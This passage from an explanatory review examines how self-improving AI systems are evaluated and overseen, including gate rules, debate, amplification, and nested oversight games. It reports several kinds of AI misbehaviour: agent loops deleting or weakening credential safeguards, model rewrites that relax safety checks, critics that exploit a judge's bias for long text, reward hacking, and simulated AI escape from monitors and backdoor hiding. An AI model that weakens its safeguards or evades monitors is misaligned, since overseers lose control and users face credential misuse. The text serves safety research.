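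*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared several rules in a live loop. In each of 200 rounds, a language model proposed up to eight changes to a program that classified types of forest cover. Each rule used the same 2,000 test cases throughout, and 50,000 separate cases measured true performance. The table covers 30 runs per rule.

| Rule | Accepted changes per run | False acceptances in all runs | Final gain in accuracy (points) |
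|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score wins | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 |
| 5% significance test for each candidate | 6.4 | 4 | 6.45 |
| 5% error budget split equally over all candidates | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 |

REUSE, Sun and colleagues' own method, returns only the verdict and divides the error budget over every history that could have occurred, as in the argument about 2^*k* histories. With a total budget of 5%, each candidate in the first round receives about 0.16%, compared with 0.003% under the equal split. By round 100, after three acceptances, the allowance is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶. REUSE can therefore accept large early gains but needs extremely strong evidence to accept later ones, which suits a task where most of the progress comes early.

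Taking the highest score did as well in the end, even though 19% of its acceptances were false. Most of those mistakes must have done little damage to accuracy. An accuracy score would not reflect the loss of a safeguard, so the comparison doesn't show that false acceptances are harmless in general.

Fresh test cases remove the dependence between candidates and the test, but producing them can take a lot of work. Using 1,000 new cases for each of 20 decisions requires 20,000 cases. A single reused set needs about 4,800 cases to keep the error bound at 0.04 after 20 answers, provided the evaluator returns only verdicts. A game can generate new cases with almost no effort, while an expert may need days to write a realistic security test.

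Giving the proposer less feedback makes a test last longer but slows the proposer, because it can't distinguish a near miss from a complete failure. Dwork and colleagues' compromise, Thresholdout, returns the score on the training data unless it differs too much from the score on the hidden data. It then returns the hidden score with random noise added. Each correction uses up part of a fixed budget, and when the budget runs out the method stops returning scores.

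Making fewer proposals reduces false acceptances, but less than proportionally. In Chen and colleagues' loop where no proposals are real improvements, cutting the number from 1,000 to 25 reduces the expected false acceptances from 6.5 to 2.9. Fewer proposals are also less likely to include a real improvement. If 1% of proposals are real improvements, 25 proposals have only a 22% chance of including at least one.

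Screening proposals before they reach the gate preserves more of the search. Suppose a preliminary check discards 90% of the worthless changes and 20% of the real improvements. The original gate would then accept about six real improvements and five worthless changes, so the worthless share of accepted changes would fall from 86% to 44%. This assumes that the check and the gate err independently.

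## What can be lost while every approved change looks safe?

Even a gate with a large, fresh and unbiased test can approve a series of changes that leaves a system less safe, because safeguards often overlap. If two rules each prevent the same harm, deleting one causes no harm that a test could find, so the gate's decision depends only on how the deletion affects task success. Such a deletion is *masked*, in the terminology of So and colleagues, and the gradual loss of spare safeguards is *masked erosion*.

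### Four safeguards

So and colleagues measured this in AppWorld, a simulation of shopping, email, payment and other apps. A language-model agent works for one user and has notes containing login details. In the "harm tasks", the note for the app it needs contains another user's working password, which the task never requires. The harness has four safeguards:

- *Owner labels*: every note names the user it belongs to.
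- *Matching rule*: the agent may use a password from the notes only if it matches the user's own.
- *Account check*: after logging in, the agent confirms that the account is the user's.
- *General warning*: the agent must use only the user's credentials and never act on anyone else's account.

The researchers tested all 16 combinations with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the agent. The table shows seven of them.

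| Safeguards in place | Harm tasks with misuse |
|---|---|
| All four | 0% |
| Owner labels only | 0% |
| Matching rule only | 0.8% |
| Account check and general warning | 5.8% |
| General warning only | 16.7% |
| Account check only | 41.7% |
| None | 69.2% |

A harness counts as protected if misuse occurs on at most 5% of harm tasks. Its *safety margin* is the smallest number of deletions that would end this protection:

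*m*(*T*) = min { |*T* \ *T*′| : *T*′ ⊆ *T*, *h*(*T*′) > 0.05 }

Here *T* is the set of safeguards in place, *T*′ is what remains after some deletions, and *h* is the misuse rate. The full harness has a margin of 2 because no single deletion ends its protection, but deleting both the owner labels and the matching rule leaves a misuse rate of 5.8%. A harness with only the matching rule is also protected, but its margin is 1.

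The exact margin depends on what the audit counts as misuse. The audit counts the account check itself as misuse when the agent runs it on the wrong account. Without this rule, the full harness would have a margin of 3.

### What a harm audit can detect

A typical batch in these experiments had 40 tasks, about four of them harm tasks. A masked deletion leaves a protected harness, so the chance of new harm on any one harm task is at most 5%. The chance that four independent harm tasks reveal any new harm is therefore at most

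1 − 0.95⁴ = 0.19

The actual chance was usually lower. Deletions that left the harness protected caused new harm on an average of 1.6% of harm tasks, so testing four tasks would reveal new harm about 6% of the time. Deletions that ended protection caused new harm on 42% of harm tasks, so testing four would reveal it about 89% of the time.

An audit would need about 200 harm tasks, each run on both versions, to have an 80% chance of detecting a new-harm rate of 0.8%. Even a perfect measurement would only confirm that misuse remains below 5%. The audit can therefore be accurate and still miss the loss of safety margin, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine's hallucination detector failed because the system had removed the detector's evidence. To measure the margin, overseers have to test what happens when another safeguard is missing.

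### Deletions that pass by chance

So and colleagues ran 411 improvement loops under ten gate rules. In 393 of them, the proposed change in each round was to delete one randomly chosen safeguard, so the researchers could see which deletions each gate allowed. In the other 18, a language model rewrote the harness freely. Most loops lasted eight rounds.

Two of the gates looked only at task success: the simple gate accepted any higher score on the batch, and the significance gate required a significant gain at the 5% level. Their behaviour depends on the standardised effect of a deletion:

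*z* = *g*√*n* / *σ*

where *g* is the true gain in success, *n* is the number of tasks in the batch, and *σ* is the standard deviation of the difference between the two versions on a task. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the simple gate accepts with probability of about Φ(*z*) and the significance gate with about Φ(*z* − 1.645). A deletion with no effect (*z* = 0) passes the simple gate about half the time, or somewhat less because that gate rejects ties, and the significance gate 5% of the time. At *z* = 3 both usually accept it, with probabilities of 99.9% and 91%.

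In AppWorld with DeepSeek, every deletion had an effect close to zero. The simple gate accepted 48% of the proposed deletions, and the significance gate accepted 4%. Five of the six loops with the simple gate ended unprotected, including four with no safeguards left, compared with none of the six loops with the significance gate.

Gates that checked only task success accepted 32 deletions that left the harness protected, and the 114 harm tasks in those test batches showed no new harm. The apparent gains in success did not carry over to new tasks, where the harnesses from the simple gate solved 35.8%, compared with 40.0% for the original.

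A significance test slows this kind of erosion but doesn't stop it, because the test can be wrong in any round, and the risk adds up. In a projection by So and colleagues, a loop with this test has a 19% chance of being unprotected by round 64 and a 77% chance by round 200.

### Deletions that raise success

The second environment, OpsSim, simulates an operations service in which the agent clears out stale entries and can delete one that is still in use. Its four safeguards, which include asking the owner before deleting anything, use up steps. With a limit of three steps per task, DeepSeek solved 30% of ordinary tasks with all four and 100% with none.

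Here the significance gate offered much less protection. For three of the models, asking the owner was the only safeguard that worked alone, yet the gate accepted 15 of 20 proposals to delete it from the full harness. Out of six runs per model, four, three and six ended unprotected. The deletions did increase success, so requiring stronger evidence of a gain would not have ruled them out.

A larger test is the usual way to reduce false acceptances without losing real improvements, but it can make this problem worse. So and colleagues demonstrated this by giving DeepSeek four steps, with which the safeguards did not reduce its performance, and then having the owner fail to reply on some tasks. The more often the owner failed to reply, the more tasks the agent lost by asking. The table shows how many of six loops with the significance gate ended unprotected; a dash means the researchers did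 not run that combination.

| Success lost by asking the owner | 20-task batches | 40-task batches | 120-task batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 0 of 6 | – |
| 3% | – | 0 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| 8% | – | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| 15% | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 | – |
| 32% | – | 4 of 6 | – |

At a cost of 15%, all six harnesses kept their protection when the batches had 20 tasks, and all six lost it when the batches had 40. The significance test counts only tasks that one version solves and the other does not. If the new version solves all of these, it needs at least five to pass, because the probability of five heads in a row is 3.1%, while that of four is 6.3%. A batch of 20 contains about three such tasks on average, and a batch of 40 contains five or six.

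The 120-task results are less reliable because So and colleagues had only 60 ordinary tasks to draw from. Many tasks appeared more than once in a batch, and counting each task once would have reversed four of the ten acceptances.

Using small batches would not solve the problem, because they would also miss useful improvements of the same size. With larger batches, a gate that scores only task success gets better at detecting any change that raises it, including the removal of a safeguard.

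When a language model wrote the changes, it rarely deleted a safeguard but often weakened the checks inside it. One rewrite limited the account check to when it was unclear who owned the note. When used as the only safeguard, the new wording allowed misuse on 63% of harm tasks, compared with 38% for the original. The free-form loops behind this finding accepted ten edits to safety text, seven of which relaxed a check. The ten edits raised success on new tasks by an average of 7.5 points.

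### The same harness with another model

Losing a safety margin may do little harm until something else changes. In one AppWorld loop, the gate rejected any version that caused new harm on the harm tasks in its batch, but it still accepted the deletion of three of the four safeguards, leaving only the matching rule. With this harness, DeepSeek misused credentials in 2.5% of runs, while Qwen3-30B, a weaker model, did so in 57.5%. Qwen3-30B misused no credentials when all four safeguards were in place, so the weaker model alone does not account for the harm.

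DeepSeek reliably followed either the owner labels or the matching rule, while Qwen3-30B depended mainly on the labels. Qwen3-30B misused credentials in 2 of 200 runs when the harness kept the labels and at least one other safeguard, in 9 of 40 with only the labels, and in 89 of 200 without the labels.

Qwen3-30B is an unlikely choice for this job, since it solves only about 5% of ordinary AppWorld tasks. With two stronger models, among the harnesses that were still protected under DeepSeek, the misuse rate was only 2.5 percentage points higher for those from the less strict gates than for those from the significance gate.

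The problem can also arise without any deletion. So and colleagues ran an existing prompt optimiser, GEPA, three times, and all three final harnesses kept the credential rules word for word. But in two of them, GEPA had rewritten the note template to tell the agent to log in with the stored password. DeepSeek still obeyed the rules, but Qwen3-30B misused credentials in 2 of 40 runs with one harness and 5 of 40 with the other. A model that So and colleagues used to flag weakened safeguards marked every safeguard in both harnesses as intact. These are too few runs to estimate a rate, but they show that protecting known rules does not stop other text from counteracting them.

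### Remedies and their costs

The next table compares five gates in AppWorld, with six loops each. All the loops began with a margin of 2.

| Gate | Extra harm runs | Loops unprotected | Average final margin | Misuse with Qwen3-30B | Ordinary tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | None | 5 | 0.33 | 48% | 36% |
| Simple, with a veto on new harm in the batch | None | 1 | 0.83 | 40% | 41% |
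| Simple, with a large harm audit | 120 per version | 0 | 1.17 | 21% | 44% |
| Simple, with each safeguard removed in turn | 30 per removed safeguard | 0 | 1.33 | 4% | 37% |
| Significance | None | 0 | 1.83 | 0.4% | 39% |

The large audit prevented the system from becoming unprotected but left five of the six harnesses with a margin of 1. The audit worked much better in a version of OpsSim where each trap had exactly one effective safeguard. There, it rejected all 23 deletions that the simple gate accepted.

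Removing each safeguard in turn measures the margin more directly. The gate accepts a version only if it would stay protected after losing any one safeguard. In AppWorld, this required extra runs but had no other measurable downside. In three-step OpsSim, it kept three of the burdensome safeguards and lowered task success by 35 points. The gate checks whether safeguards work but doesn't protect their wording, and in all three free-form loops it let the matching rule become weaker.

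The other remedy is to freeze the safety text by undoing any edit to it before the test. Four free-form loops with frozen text had the highest task success of any free-form group. Their misuse rate was zero with DeepSeek and 1.9% with Qwen3-30B. In three-step OpsSim, freezing only the rule about asking the owner kept all six loops protected but lowered success by five points.

Freezing text takes little effort, but someone must know which text matters. One final harness contained a new tip, outside the frozen text, that discouraged extra account checks. Freezing also assumes that the safeguard is worth the work it prevents. Overseers could reasonably decide to give up some safety margin when a full set of safeguards prevents 70% of the work, but they never faced that decision because the gates scored only success.

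### How strong the evidence is

These experiments cover two environments, with one kind of harm and four written safeguards in each. The researchers planted the deletions in most loops, so the results show how gates respond to deletions, not how often real systems propose them. Strong models also avoided some harms without a written rule. In a customer-service simulation, DeepSeek still asked for confirmation before each of the 136 changes to customer records after the researchers deleted the instruction to do so.

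Before running the tests, So and colleagues registered 177 predictions. Of these, 113 held, 49 failed, 9 held in part and 6 could not be scored. Only 7 of the 14 tests behind the main claims turned out as predicted. Among the other seven, three effects were smaller than predicted, two were larger, and two gates that checked for harm did worse than expected. None of these results reversed a main claim, but they make the size of the effects less certain than their direction. The explanation that deletions in AppWorld pass by chance came only after a prediction of real gains there had failed to replicate. The result for 20-task and 40-task batches is better supported, because a simulation predicted it in advance.

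### Safe separately, unsafe together

Additions that are safe individually can also be dangerous in combination. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant whose authorised group can access a list of bank accounts. One update adds Bob to the group, and another adds a new account to the list. Each update is safe alone, but together they give Bob access to the new account.

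The researchers paired updates to different parts of a harness, such as its memory and its tools, and kept only pairs in which each update was safe and useful alone. On three sets of tasks, 22 of 157 pairs, 2 of 11 and 19 of 1,243 were unsafe together. They also found 18 sets of three updates that were unsafe although every pair within them was safe. A test of the complete harness would catch such a failure only if one of its tasks used all the relevant parts at once. With three types of component, the number of combinations grows with the cube of the number of stored items, so the researchers instead used a monitor that checked likely combinations just before the agent acted. This reduced the failure rate to at most 1.27%, and the monitor had to check between a fifth and a third of the actions.

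The risk a piece of information poses also depends on how an agent stores it. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents (2026)* points out that the same content may be harmless in one conversation, unsafe as a lasting memory and critical once it becomes a workflow rule.

Sometimes harm is visible in the system's behaviour but not in the evidence the gate uses. *DoppelVet* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a simulation in which an agent must reach a destination without disturbing sushi on a conveyor belt. Two updates can earn the same score in the same number of steps, although only one leaves the sushi alone. The paper's method searches for an alternative update that gives the gate identical results but behaves differently, then asks a judge model which of the two is less safe. In tests with ten rounds of self-improvement in such small simulated worlds, the method cut the share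 of runs with a safety decline at some point from 30.39% to 0.43%. But the judge compares behaviour under the current model, so it would probably miss a masked deletion, as the gate would.

### Failures that persist after discovery

A new rule can expose a lost safeguard just as a new model can. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang and colleagues had language models make programs more efficient when those programs must check permission before each protected action. One change was to store the result and check again only when the version number of the user's access token changed. The programs passed every test. The researchers then added a rule under which revoking a permission higher up could cancel the user's permission without changing that number. Programs that relied on the stored result kept acting without permission, while the original program, which checked every time,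 remained correct.

New tests revealed the fault, but in 22 of 48 runs the system kept choosing the same unsafe program through round 100 because it ranked its archived programs by scores from before the rule changed. Each of those 22 archives also contained a correct program. In a matched comparison over 60 rounds, updating the scores left no programs that were unsafe on the main tests and reduced the number that failed on new combinations of events from 25 to 3.

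It also matters which program the system retests. In a related experiment with 72 runs, retesting only the program used as the starting point for the next edit left 22 unsafe programs running, while retesting the program about to run left none.

Even without a change of rules, a system may reject every alternative and keep a failed program. Recovery then depends partly on whether the next repair starts from the failed program or the original. Three weaker models tried to repair their own failed programs, 42 in total. After six rounds, 14 were still unsafe when the models edited the failed version, compared with one when they edited the original. The starting point made almost no difference for the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

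In another experiment, all 66 of Sonnet's runs ended with a correct program, but 39 had run an unsafe one before it was repaired. Zhang and colleagues prevented this by returning to an earlier program that passed the current tests, or by pausing if there was none. Across 288 runs with this rule, every final program was correct and service costs fell by an average of 43.5%. Without the rule, savings reached 60.9%, but only 193 final programs were fully correct. These savings exclude the cost of testing, which was higher than the savings when each version handled only one batch of work.

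Rollback responds to a detected failure, but masked erosion produces none while the model stays the same. Rollback would therefore help only if someone retested the harness when the model changed, as So and colleagues recommend. The rollback experiments also started with a correct program and relied on people to state the rules. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents (2026)* treats it as an open question whether a loop can preserve a safety property over many rounds when no person influences its goals, feedback, updates or actions.

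## Can a chain of overseers check a system stronger than any of them?

In the rollback experiments, people wrote the rules that every program had to satisfy. Overseers of a much stronger system might be unable to write such rules, or to tell whether a change satisfied them. They could have an AI evaluator as capable as the system judge instead, but then they would need a reason to trust that evaluator, and also any AI they used to check it. This regress is the basis of Gumbau Mezquita's objection that any supervisor able to audit a general AI would need auditing itself.

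*Scalable oversight* covers methods meant to let weaker overseers supervise stronger systems. The main proposals end the chain with an overseer who is weaker than the system but already trusted, usually a person. Each proposal depends on an assumption about why that overseer's share of the work stays manageable.

### Iterated amplification

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed training a model to imitate a team made up of a person and several copies of the model itself:

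1. The person receives a question and breaks it into subquestions.
2. Copies of the current model answer the subquestions, and the person combines their answers.
3. The model trains to predict the team's final answer directly.
4. The person repeats the process with the improved model, which can now help with harder questions.

The model's answers are random at first, so the person does all the work. The model learns to answer the questions that the person can answer alone, then those that the person can answer with the model's help, and so on. The person only has to divide questions and combine answers. To compare two designs for a transit system, for example, the person might ask the model about costs, usefulness and risks, and each of these questions can be divided further.

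The regress stops if we assume that a person coordinating several copies of the model does better than one copy alone. Even if ten copies working together do only slightly better than one, the model can still learn from them.

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five algorithmic tasks. In one, the model had to apply a reshuffling of 64 items up to 64 times and say where an item ended up. Applying it 20 times is the same as applying it ten times and then ten times more, so the question splits into two easier ones. The model learned all five tasks almost as fast as it did when trained on correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to divide a question, while training on correct answers took tens of millions. But a hand-written algorithm took the person's place, so the experiment shows that the training can work when good ways of dividing the question exist,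 not that people can find them for real problems.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version of amplification in which a person, helped by a model, also inspects that model as it changes during training.

### Recursive reward modelling

In reward modelling, a user gives feedback on an agent's behaviour, a reward model learns to predict that feedback, and the agent trains to score well on the reward model. This fails when the user can't tell good results from bad ones. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, suggested using earlier agents to help:

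1. The user trains an agent *A*₁ on a task whose results the user can evaluate unaided.
2. *A*₁ helps the user evaluate the results of a harder task, for instance by summarising data or checking one part of the work.
3. The user's assisted feedback trains the next agent, *A*₂, on the harder task.
4. *A*₂ then helps the user evaluate *A*₃, and so on.

To train an agent that writes research papers, a user might first train one that checks whether the experiments were done correctly. That helper must be evaluated too, which may require another helper. This chain ends if evaluating a result is easier than producing it, because each helper then has a simpler job than the agent it helps to judge.

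Leike and colleagues note that judging the answer to a yes-or-no question may be as hard as finding it. They argue that judging becomes the easier task if the user also asks for an explanation. A gate's verdict is a yes-or-no answer, so by this reasoning overseers should require an AI evaluator to give its reasons.

The user must also divide the evaluation without leaving anything out. If no helper examines some aspect of the result, the new agent may change it in any direction. In the terms used for gates, this would increase *U*(outside), the number of undetected harmful changes that the evaluator does not cover. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent propose how to divide the evaluation and a second look for omissions, but the second agent could miss some too.

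### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed in *AI safety via debate* that two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Both state an answer to the same question, then take turns making short statements. The judge picks the side that gave the most true and useful information, and each system is trained to win. The central assumption is that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

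A debate can settle a question much too large for the judge. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below 2¹⁰⁰, and Bob says her count is wrong. Alice must then give a count for each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of these counts is also wrong, and Bob points to a wrong one. Alice divides that half again, and after about 100 rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to add up Alice's counts and check whether one number is prime.

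Irving and colleagues compare debate with results in complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. A judge who works in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length) and sees a single proposed solution can handle problems in the class NP. With perfect debaters, the same judge can handle every problem in PSPACE, a class that contains NP and is probably much larger. This result shows what debate could achieve with perfect play, but it doesn't predict what trained models will do.

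"AI Safety via Debate" reports an experiment with images of handwritten digits. A classifier that saw only six pixels of an image was right 59.4% of the time. In the debate version, two programs chose the pixels. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false digit that it had to name in advance. The classifier chose the true digit over the false one on 88.9% of images. The programs could choose which pixels to show but could not falsify them, and a debate about a real system needs evidence that is equally hard to fake. A critic who read the Darwin Gödel Machine's code could have pointed out the deleted logging, but a judge who saw only the altered log could not have confirmed the deletion.

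The original theory also assumed that the honest side had an unrealistic amount of computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduces protocols in which the honest side can win with a polynomial number of steps even if the dishonest side uses exponentially many.

### Weak-to-strong supervision

Burns and colleagues took a different approach in 2023, in which a weak supervisor labels examples without any help and a stronger model trains on those labels. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes the usual experiment. Researchers train a small model on correct labels, train a large model on the small one's labels, and train another copy of the large model on correct labels to find its ceiling. The result is the *performance gap recovered*:

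PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the stronger student scores 75%, and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered 75% of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. To do this, the student must learn what the labels were meant to teach instead of copying the supervisor's mistakes.

That assumption can fail when the data change. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) reports that the basic method often left the strong model worse than its weak supervisors when the data came from a different distribution. The paper's remedy learns how much weight to give each of several weak supervisors, and it beat other methods by more than 30% on such tasks. A self-improving system is likely to face this problem because later versions may take on work that earlier ones never did.

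### A toy chain

Overseers could also build a chain in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees a stronger one still. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) call this nested scalable oversight and treat each link as a game between a Guard, which tries to catch bad behaviour, and a stronger Houdini, which tries to get away with it.

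Their model uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. A player rated 400 points below an opponent has a 1 in 11 chance of winning. The toy example below is a simple case of the model, with equal steps and links that succeed or fail independently:

link success = 1 / (1 + 10^((gap − advantage)/400))

The *gap* is the difference in general skill between the two models in a link. The *advantage* is how many points easier it is to check than to deceive when both models have the same general skill. Every link must succeed, so a chain of *n* links succeeds with probability (link success)^*n*. The table divides a total gap of 400 points equally among the links.

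| Links | Gap per link | No advantage | 400-point advantage | 800-point advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 2 | 200 | 6% | 58% | 94% |
| 4 | 100 | 2% | 52% | 93% |
| 8 | 50 | 0.1% | 37% | 90% |

Adding links makes each one more likely to succeed but gives the chain more places to fail. With no advantage, the Guard is always the weaker player and wins less than half the time, however small the gap, so adding links only lowers the chain's chance of success. With a 400-point advantage, a second link raises that chance, but no link can succeed more than 91% of the time, and a chain of eight links succeeds less often than a single link.

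Engels and colleagues show that as the advantage grows, the best number of links approaches the total gap multiplied by ln(10)/400, which is about 2.3 for a gap of 400 points and 6.9 for 1,200. A larger advantage therefore does not justify a much longer chain. Chains help only if checking is easier than deceiving, and adding links eventually stops helping.

### Four oversight games

The toy example gives checking the same advantage at every level of skill. Engels and colleagues tested whether this holds by having language models play both sides of four games:

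- In Mafia, villagers try to identify a secret killer through discussion and votes.
- In Debate, a judge decides which of two debaters is right.
- In Backdoor Code, an attacker hides a fault in a program. The program must still pass its original tests but fail on an input that the attacker chooses, and an auditor looks for the fault.
- In Wargames, an AI at a fictional company tries to escape over five simulated months while a monitor tries to stop it. Another model narrates the events and decides who won.

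The researchers compared each model's rating in these roles with its general rating on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's preferences. They then estimated how often a chain with the best number of links would succeed across a 400-point gap.

| Game | Effect of greater general skill | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Helped both sides, villagers more | 13.5% |
| Debate | Helped judges but not debaters | 51.7% |
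| Backdoor Code | Helped both sides, attackers more | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Helped monitors but hardly the escaping AI | 9.4% |

A judge in Debate can win half the time by guessing, so Debate's much higher figure exaggerates its advantage over the others. The estimates also fall as the gap widens, with Debate levelling off near 50%.

Backdoor Code may be less worrying than its ratings suggest. Stronger attackers won more often because more of their backdoors worked, but the working backdoors were no harder to detect. However, these backdoors were simple, and people could often spot them easily.

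The four percentages are not reliable estimates for real oversight, because the researchers told the models to deceive, measured single links rather than whole chains, and assumed that the trends would continue in straight lines. The results are more useful as a guide to which games favour overseers. In those games, the Guard starts ahead and gains more from greater general skill than the Houdini does.

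### Does a critic help a weaker judge?

Later experiments tested whether debate helps a weaker judge reach better verdicts. Many compared it with *consultancy*, in which one model argues for an answer without an opponent. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), earlier studies found judges less accurate under consultancy than under debate when researchers assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time. This setup may overstate debate's advantage, because the consultant had to defend answers it would not otherwise give.

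*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) avoided this problem. A strong model proposed its own solution to a programming or logic problem and argued for it. In the debate condition, the same model also played a critic, which could agree or disagree. A weaker judge saw the problem and the exchange and decided whether the solution was correct. The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions.

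| Strong model and judge | Problems solved alone (strong model, judge) | Change in judge's score with a critic |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B, code | 74%, 65% | +14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, logic | 63%, 13% | +14.0 points |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5, logic | 61%, 29% | +15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B, code | 68%, 59% | +1.4 points (not significant) |
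| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B, code | 65%, 52% | −0.2 points (not significant) |

In the three successful pairs, the critic lowered the judge's rate of accepting wrong solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the rate of rejecting correct ones hardly changed. The critic gave the judge something specific to check, such as an input on which the program failed.

Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. Neither condition held in the two unsuccessful pairs. The judge's own ability to solve the problems doesn't explain the pattern, since the Gemini judge could solve only 13% of them. With only five pairs, the two-condition explanation is still a hypothesis, but overseers could measure both conditions before relying on a critic.

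In these experiments, a single good criticism provided almost all the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. This matters for the theory because the PSPACE argument depends on long exchanges.

Debate may not be the best format for the weakest judges. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two models work through their disagreement step by step instead of debating. Compared with debate, this raised the weakest judge's result by 6.3% but lowered those of two stronger judges by 3.7% and 2.8%. The pattern appeared with only one of the two pairs of models; with the other, judge ability made no significant difference.

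### Training against the judge

Debate might stop helping a judge once the debaters learn what persuades it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this with mathematics problems. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on the verdicts of a smaller judge that stayed fixed throughout. In the baseline, the judge saw only the proposed solution. In the debate version, they also trained the same model as a critic, with a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. They measured accuracy against an answer key that was not used in training.

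In the baseline, rewards kept rising while accuracy fell and the judge's verdicts became less reliable. With a critic, the verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy held near its peak of 74.7%. The baseline peaked at 72.6% and a model trained with the answer key reached 77.3%, so debate recovered about 45% of the difference. The stable accuracy probably matters more than the two-point gain, because overseers without an answer key would not know when to stop training.

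The critic could exploit the judge too. In early runs, its criticisms grew longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long text. A gate that relied on such a critic would reject nearly every change, including real improvements. Kenton and colleagues prevented this by limiting criticisms to 150 words, which also ruled out longer arguments that might have helped. They expect players trained by debate to exploit the judge unless designers restrict them. They also describe concurrent work by Wells and colleagues, in which accuracy rose but the critic learned to win with false objections.

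### Is checking easier than producing?

Leike and colleagues support this assumption with the widely held belief that P and NP are different, meaning that some solutions are quick to check but slow to find. For example, finding a route that visits every point in a network exactly once can take a very long time, but checking a proposed route is quick.

The analogy fits improvements better than it fits safety. Running a program can show that it solves a problem, but no single run can show that a change has no hidden fault. A critic can make the judge's work easy by finding one input that exposes a fault. Most of the difficulty is in that search, and an attacker who planted the fault already knows where it is. A masked deletion is even harder to expose, because no test of the current system would reveal any harm. The critic would have to explain what would happen if another safeguard failed.

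*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether judging answers, then judging those judgements, gets easier at each level. People answered school mathematics questions, others judged pairs of answers, others judged pairs of those judgements, and a last group judged the results of that third stage. Accuracy rose from 66% for the initial answers to 83%, 91% and 94% at the successive levels of judging. But each level built on more work than the last, and a majority vote among separate answers reached 86% with as much total effort as the highest level. Extra work could therefore account for much of the improvement.

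The results were weaker when AI models wrote the answers and criticisms. On harder mathematics questions, people were right 44% of the time alone and 69% after reading two answers from a large Qwen model. Reading the model's criticisms of those answers raised this to 70%, but another level of criticism lowered it to 66%. That drop is about three questions out of 64, so it may be chance, but the steady gains of the human-only experiment did not recur. Chains made up entirely of AI models had clear difficulty with the higher levels. These experiments show that people can check honest mistakes more easily with such help, but not that they can detect deception, because nobody was trying to mislead the next level.

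### Do errors compound?

Christiano and colleagues saw a small loss of accuracy at each level of their mathematical tasks, because one correct answer required several correct answers from the level below. Leike and colleagues say that whether mistakes grow along the chain is an important open question. They suggest that groups of agents, or agents trained to look for mistakes, might correct errors before they spread. If designers could keep the errors within a fixed limit, trust in each agent would justify trust in the next, as in a proof by induction.

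The toy example is more pessimistic because it has no correction and its links fail independently. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that real links may depend on each other in ways that help or hurt. If the links tend to succeed on the same easy cases, the chain does better than multiplying their success rates would suggest. Four links that each succeed 85% of the time give 52% if they are independent, but 85% if they always succeed or fail together. However, a compromised overseer could help its successor escape detection, which would make later failures more likely.

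A self-improving system may need a new chain for every major change, so the risk of failure accumulates. Even if each chain succeeded 99% of the time, the chance of at least one failure would reach 50% after 69 independent changes.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl et al., 2025) offers a partial reply that does not require perfect oversight. It concerns an AI agent that might sabotage research inside an AI company, and it depends on four claims: the agent has become good at debate, this skill makes it mostly honest, it stays about as honest after deployment, and its work can tolerate some errors. The last claim is plausible when individual mistakes do little damage, but less so for changes to logs, tests or safeguards, where wrongly accepting one change can weaken every later check.

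### Is human judgement a firm enough base?

A person at the base of the chain may believe false statements or fail to follow the argument. Irving and colleagues recognised both problems in 2018. A debate explores only one line of argument, so the honest side may lose if that line depends on something the judge refuses to believe. They suggested majority votes, training judges, and giving more weight to people who judge well. They also proposed rewarding a debater who admits ignorance and can justify it, since honestly admitting ignorance is much less dangerous than lying successfully.

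In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested human judges in experiments with 507 people. The judges considered questions about unfamiliar technologies, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each question had one true and one false answer. About half the judges began with a false general belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposing answers in short written statements.

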